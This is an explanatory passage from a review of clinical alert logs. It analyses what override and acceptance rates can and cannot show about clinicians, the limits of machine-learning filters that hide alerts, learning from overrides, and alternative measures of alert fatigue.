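Anyone who draws conclusions from an alert log is judging whether the clinician noticed the alert, read it, believed it, acted on it, or would have acted differently without it. An entry marked as an override or an acceptance doesn't establish any of these by itself. Override rates become more useful once researchers know how often the alerts are right. But many uses of the data, including software that learns from overrides, depend on assumptions about the clinician that the log can't confirm.

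### Five questions about one click

The table shows how the answers can differ. Most of the cases come from studies described earlier, but the one about the nurse who is called away is invented.

| | Logged as an override | Logged as an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Logged but not noticed | A resident closes a second alert that has appeared in the same place as the first | A doctor signs a pre-ticked drug order, apparently by mistake |
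| Noticed but not read | A junior doctor recognises a heart-tracing alert by its look and cancels it | A clinician accepts an alert in about two seconds |
| Read but not believed | A doctor types that the patient is not on the drug in question | An intensive care nurse assesses a patient only because hospital policy requires it |
| Believed but not acted on | A doctor chooses "will monitor" and never orders the test | A nurse agrees to call the doctor about possible sepsis but is called away |
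| Acted on but nothing changed | A doctor answers "already discussed" | A doctor orders an antibiotic, which sets off a sepsis alert, and then accepts the alert |

A clinician who believes an alert may still override it because it came at a bad moment. Bell and colleagues observed that prescribers overrode alerts about preventing blood clots more often on ward rounds. Bad timing may be the reason, since the advice was presumably just as convincing there.

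Chart review doesn't fully show whether clinicians who override an alert disbelieve it, or believe it but don't act on it. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers accepted "will monitor as recommended" as a valid reason for an override. An override judged appropriate can therefore mean that the alert was wrong, or that it was right and the clinician said they would follow it.

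Researchers sometimes infer why clinicians acted from what they did after an alert. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* covers 96 alerts about preventive care and chronic disease. It counts a response if the clinician opened a set of orders, placed an order or recorded a diagnosis, and assumes that the alert prompted the action. But the clinician may have planned the order anyway. A clinician who read the alert carefully and decided not to act on it scores 0, the same as one who never looked at it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care.

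### Two clinicians with the same override rate

The sepsis alert in the earlier example fired for 114 patients, of whom 16 had sepsis and 98 did not. Suppose one clinician examines every patient and is always right, while another reads nothing and dismisses 86% of the alerts at random.

| | Perfect clinician | Random clinician |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts overridden | 98 of 98 | about 84 of 98 |
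| True alerts overridden | 0 of 16 | about 14 of 16 |
| Override rate | 86% | 86% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 100% | 86% |

The override rate is the same, but the random clinician misses about 14 of the 16 patients with sepsis. The general formula shows why the rate cannot tell the two apart:

override rate = *p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

*p* is the positive predictive value, and *m* and *f* are the shares of true and false alerts that the clinician overrides. A hospital that knows *p* and the override rate still has one equation with two unknowns, *m* and *f*. At these values, *m* could be anything from 0 to 100%. A third clinician who overrode all 16 true alerts and 82 of the false ones would also have an override rate of 86%.

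A small chart review could distinguish the two clinicians in the table. A reviewer who read 20 of the random clinician's overrides would have a 95% chance of finding at least one patient with sepsis (1 − 0.86²⁰). Most real clinicians fall between these extremes, so telling them apart would take a larger sample. Overriding a true alert isn't always a mistake, because the patient may already be receiving antibiotics.

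### When nine in ten alerts are right

Now suppose that a better model raises the positive predictive value to 90%, so that 90 of every 100 alerts are true. A clinician who still overrides 86 of them can have overridden at most 10 false alerts. The other 76 or more must have concerned patients with sepsis. The same reasoning gives a minimum for any alert:

share of alerts that were true but overridden ≥ override rate − (1 − *p*)

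The minimum is zero for the original alert, so an 86% override rate is not evidence of a problem. The minimum is 76% for the better alert, so the hospital should find out why clinicians are overriding so many correct alerts. The clinicians may be missing sick patients, or the alerts may come after treatment has started.

The AI Consult trial provides a check on this formula. A panel of doctors rated the advice in 918 of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and clinicians rejected 232 of the 1,000. Even if they rejected all 82 alerts that were not rated safe and appropriate, at least 232 − 82 = 150 rejections must have been of good advice. The panel counted 206 such rejections.

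Acceptances become harder to interpret as alerts improve. Someone who accepted all 114 of the original sepsis alerts would be right 14% of the time, and the mistakes would soon be obvious. With the better model, someone who accepts every alert without reading it is right 90% of the time. A clinician who judged every alert correctly would accept 90% of them, and a few unusual patients could hide the difference between the two. A reviewer would need to check 29 acceptances by the clinician who doesn't read the alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false alert, and about 300 if the alerts were 99% accurate.

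### Override rates as a stand-in for false alerts

Researchers sometimes use override rates to estimate how many alerts are false. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) tested an AI alert for possible mistakes in the care of heart surgery patients. A statistical model learned from past records which drugs and tests patients in a given condition usually received, and flagged decisions that differed from this pattern. For example, it produced an alert when a patient stayed longer than planned and nobody reordered their thyroid drug after it ran out.

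Fifteen doctors, in groups of three, judged 222 of these alerts. An alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful. By that standard, 25% of the lowest-scoring alerts and 66% of the highest-scoring ones were true. The researchers wrote that these figures compared favourably with the 49–96% override rates for drug safety alerts, assuming that override rates are close to false-alert rates. On that assumption, 4–51% of the drug alerts would be true.

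The override rate equals the share of false alerts only if clinicians override as many true alerts as they accept false ones. Chart reviews suggest that these two numbers often differ, so the override rate is a poor estimate of the share of false alerts. In the outpatient study described earlier, clinicians overrode 52.6% of alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, clinicians justifiably overrode about 28% of all alerts (0.526 × 0.53). The share of false alerts could be higher than that if clinicians also accepted false ones, or lower because some appropriate overrides concern correct alerts.

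The comparison is also between the opinions of specialists reading charts online and the clicks of doctors while working. Hauskrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not account for interruptions or alert fatigue. The specialists often disagreed, with kappas for usefulness between 0.18 and 0.60. The study is good evidence that alerts with higher scores tended to be more useful, but not that clinicians would override the study's alerts less often than drug warnings.

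### Models that learn which alerts to hide

Some researchers train models to predict which alerts clinicians will override, so that the software can hide them. The alerts are rule-based, and the AI filters them. In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese hospital. Their inputs included the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the individual doctor's ID. Their best model had an area under the curve of 0.94. They propose that when the model predicts a doctor will reject an alert, the software should show a passive alert or none, and send the doctor a weekly email listing all the alerts.

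A model that has the doctor's ID as an input can learn that a certain doctor rejects nearly every alert. It would then hide alerts from the doctor who may need them most, while a more attentive colleague treating the same patient would still see them.

The usual way of scoring such filters can miss this problem. An earlier model from Vanderbilt could have hidden 54% of medication alerts while hiding only 0.9% of the alerts that clinicians had accepted. That score counts a hidden alert as an error only if a clinician had accepted it. Suppose again that 20 alerts are relevant and doctors override 10 of them. A filter that predicted the doctors' responses perfectly would hide those 10 relevant alerts and have an error rate of zero.

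Vanderbilt's next project shows that predictions of this kind often lead to bad suggestions. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained models on almost 3 million firings of 139 alerts and turned the patterns into 1,727 suggested exclusions. They classified 96 as helpful, either because the hospital had already made a similar change or because clinicians agreed with the suggestion. One was to turn off the warning about anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy on the ward for women who had already given birth. Together, the 96 would have removed 9.3% of firings.

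Another suggestion was to stop showing a critical alert about suicidal thoughts to staff from a behavioral health consultation service, because they seldom accepted it. Clinicians rejected this, saying that the staff member's department did not affect whether the patient needed an assessment. They thought the low acceptance might call for more training. The model had correctly predicted that staff would not accept the alert, but that did not mean the alert was unnecessary.

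The labels may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues counted "acknowledge/override warning" as not accepting the alert. In Chen and colleagues' study of smoking alerts, which used the same vendor's software, that label also covered completed screenings. If any of Vanderbilt's alerts worked that way, the model would have learned to classify completed tasks as dismissed alerts.

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, put into routine use a filter that suppressed some reminders about shingles vaccination. Doctors at New York University's clinics had responded to a passive version of the reminder in about 16% of visits, but rates for individual clinicians ranged from 0% to 92%. The clinician's own history was the most important factor in whether the model suppressed a reminder. The team switched the filter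 on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. It suppressed reminders for 44% of the scheduled appointments that would have had one, and vaccine orders averaged 326 a week with the filter on and 331 with it off.

This comparison is better evidence than a prediction score because it measures what happened to vaccinations when the reminders were hidden. It suggests that most of the hidden reminders had little effect. But with only three weeks in each condition, the data don't rule out a loss of more than a tenth of orders. The researchers also note that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders. A filter that keeps learning from its own results may therefore never correct a mistake, because it gets no data on clinicians who would have started paying attention to the reminders it hides.

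Filters of this kind are still rare. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of AI methods for improving hospital medication alerts. Two predicted clinicians' responses, and neither model was in use. None of the ten studies tested its model at an outside hospital. It is safer to base filters on facts about the patient than on clinicians' clicks. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* does this with records of drugs that patients have tolerated.

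### Overrides as expert feedback

Other researchers want AI systems to learn from overrides instead of avoiding them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares an override to the human feedback that developers use to train language models, in which people choose the better of two answers. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has also expressed a preference, and the patient's later health is some evidence of who was right.

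Their main example is a recommendation that a primary care clinician start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces hospital admissions for the condition. They divide overrides into five types, each with a different lesson for the system:

| Type | Example | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has said they don't take their tablets, but the chart doesn't mention it | Add the missing information |
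| Judgment | An experienced doctor considers the patient's potassium too high | Improve the recommendation |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but has no time to explain the drug at this visit | Leave the override out of the training data |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Take the clinic's rule into account |
| Capability | The clinician has never started this drug and refers the patient to be safe | Give the clinician more support |

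A click alone doesn't show which of these types a response is, so software has to infer the type from the clinician's history, colleagues' responses and any reason given. Acceptances are ambiguous too. Singh and colleagues imagine an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations, including this one, without evaluating them. Her acceptance is almost no evidence of whether the drug is right for the patient, but a simple learning system would count it as an endorsement.

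They call the most serious danger "suppression bias". If 35 of 50 clinicians override a correct recommendation to start a drug because they lack the skill to do so, the system may classify the advice as bad and stop giving it.

The proposed remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are more capable in the relevant area. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative, *a*, to the recommendation, *r*, is:

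P(*a* preferred to *r*) = σ(β × [R(*a*) − R(*r*)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

R is the value of each option for that patient in that clinic, and κ is the clinician's capability on a scale from 0 to 1. The function σ turns the result into a probability. When β is small, the probability stays close to 50% whatever the options' values, so the clinician's choice is weak evidence of which option is better.

As a simplified example of how the weighting could work, suppose that the 35 clinicians who override have a capability of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have 0.9. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, each override has a weight of 0.3 and each acceptance a weight of 1.0, so the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 15 to 10.5. If β₀ is 0.5 instead, the overrides outweigh the acceptances by 24.5 to 21. The remedy therefore depends on both choosing β₀ and β₁ well and measuring capability accurately.

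The method estimates a clinician's capability partly from how well the system's current view of the best option predicts the clinician's choices. A clinician who rightly disagrees with the system could therefore score lower than the clinician who accepts 95% of its advice. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the results against patients' outcomes. They also acknowledge that sicker patients may receive different treatment, so a bad outcome after an override doesn't prove that the override was wrong.

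A more basic objection is that the five types assume clinicians consider a recommendation before rejecting it. None of them covers an alert that the clinician closed unread, although evidence from logs and interviews suggests that this is common. Singh and colleagues expect better data from chronic care, where a clinician responsible for 200 patients would receive 400 to 600 recommendations a week. That is about five times the number of reminders that the typical clinician received in Ancker and colleagues' study. If heavy exposure makes clinicians less attentive, the setting that produces the most data could also produce many overrides that express no preference.

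The framework grew out of work on a single deployment, and the researchers say that validation is under way. Even without the mathematics, a hospital could use the framework's distinction between reasons for overriding to decide whether to change the alert or help the clinician. It is still unknown whether software can identify those reasons reliably.

### Testing a measure of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is hard to study partly because researchers seldom say how they would identify it. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, twelve reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Only one review stated how it measured fatigue, and it used the number of alerts, which reflects clinicians' exposure to alerts rather than the effect on them.

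Ray and colleagues suggest that similar override rates across alert types would be a stronger sign of fatigue than differing rates. This is plausible because a clinician who has stopped reading alerts would treat them all alike. But a fatigued clinician may still recognise a few important alerts by their titles, so differing rates don't rule out fatigue.

Their proposed measure, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, has a clear advantage over the override rate because it would not count correct overrides as signs of fatigue. The perfect clinician in the sepsis example overrides 86% of alerts but responds appropriately to all of them.

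But it can fail when most alerts are false. Suppose a clinician at first reads all 114 sepsis alerts and acts on 14 of the 16 true ones and 20 of the 98 false ones. Later, the clinician stops reading the alerts and dismisses them all.

| | At first | After the clinician stops reading |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to true alerts | 14 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Appropriate responses to false alerts | 78 of 98 | 98 of 98 |
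| All appropriate responses | 92 of 114 (81%) | 98 of 114 (86%) |

The appropriate response rate rises by five percentage points even though the clinician now misses every patient with sepsis. The rate can also fall when a clinician's behaviour hasn't changed. If a better model raised the share of true alerts from 14% to 50%, the rate for someone who dismissed every alert would fall from 86% to 50%.

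Researchers could avoid both errors by calculating the rate separately for true and false alerts. In the example, the rate for true alerts falls from 88% to zero. But this method takes a lot of work. At a positive predictive value of 14%, researchers would have to review more than 700 alerts to find 100 true ones, and do so at least twice to detect a change.

The measure also depends on when the baseline begins. Clinicians who already receive many alerts, like those in Ancker and colleagues' study, may have stopped paying attention before the count starts. A new alert at a hospital with few others would give a better baseline. Ray and colleagues describe their proposal as hypothetical and recommend testing whether declines follow increases in workload, distrust or the number of alerts.

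### What other measures would add

Each of the following measures could answer some of the questions that a click leaves open.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Whether there was time to read the alert | Whether the clinician used that time to read it |
| Chart review | Whether the response suited the patient | Whether the alert influenced the response |
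| Silent controls | How much the alert changed care on average | Whether any one clinician read or believed it |
| Planted test alerts | Whether clinicians catch a known error | How they treat alerts they don't suspect of being tests |
| Brief questions | What the clinician remembers and believes | What they would really have done without the alert |

Dwell time is easy to collect because many systems already record it, but long times are hard to interpret. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, alerts stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds when doctors opened them without going straight to the patient's record. The doctors may have been reading or talking to someone. Language-model alerts could make dwell time somewhat more informative, since a clinician can't already know what a new message says.

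Automated follow-up of alerts takes less work than chart review but is less precise. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* tracked 11,428 medication alerts and found that 56% later disappeared. The rate was 81% for drug-interaction alerts but only 48% for duplicate-prescription alerts. An alert can disappear because a doctor followed it or because a course of treatment ended as planned.

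Silent controls deal with the fifth question, whether the alert changed anything. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly compares, for each case, the decisions of people who saw an AI's advice with those of people who did not. It divides the drop in disagreement with the AI by the share who disagreed without seeing the advice. If 40% disagree without seeing the advice and 28% disagree after seeing it, the acceptance rate is 12 ÷ 40 = 30%, whereas a log would show that 72% of people agreed with the AI. The paper sets the rate to zero for cases in which people moved away from the advice. In small groups, this could create an apparent effect by chance, because only random moves towards the advice count.

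Planted test alerts would be most useful when the AI is accurate, because its own errors are too rare to show which clinicians are checking. A hospital could insert a few alerts with an obvious mistake, such as a warning about a drug the patient isn't taking, and see who notices. But deliberately wrong advice about a real patient could cause harm, and clinicians who knew about the tests might trust genuine alerts less. Testing in a training record would be safer, although people may be more careful there than at work.

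The most direct way to find out whether a clinician read an alert is to ask brief questions. Software could ask a small random sample of users what the alert said, whether they agreed and whether they had already planned to act. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study in which 180 nurses and 107 providers (doctors and others who can prescribe) evaluated 362 sepsis alerts. Thirty percent of the nurses and 9% of the providers said an alert had changed the patient's management. This gap suggests that the same alerts can be more useful to one group than another, a difference that would be lost in a single response rate. But people may misjudge what they would have done without the alert, and too many questions would interrupt clinicians again.

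Different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same clinician. Suppose the perfect clinician would have found all 16 patients with sepsis without the alert. Chart reviewers would judge every response appropriate, but a trial with silent controls would show that the alert had changed nothing.
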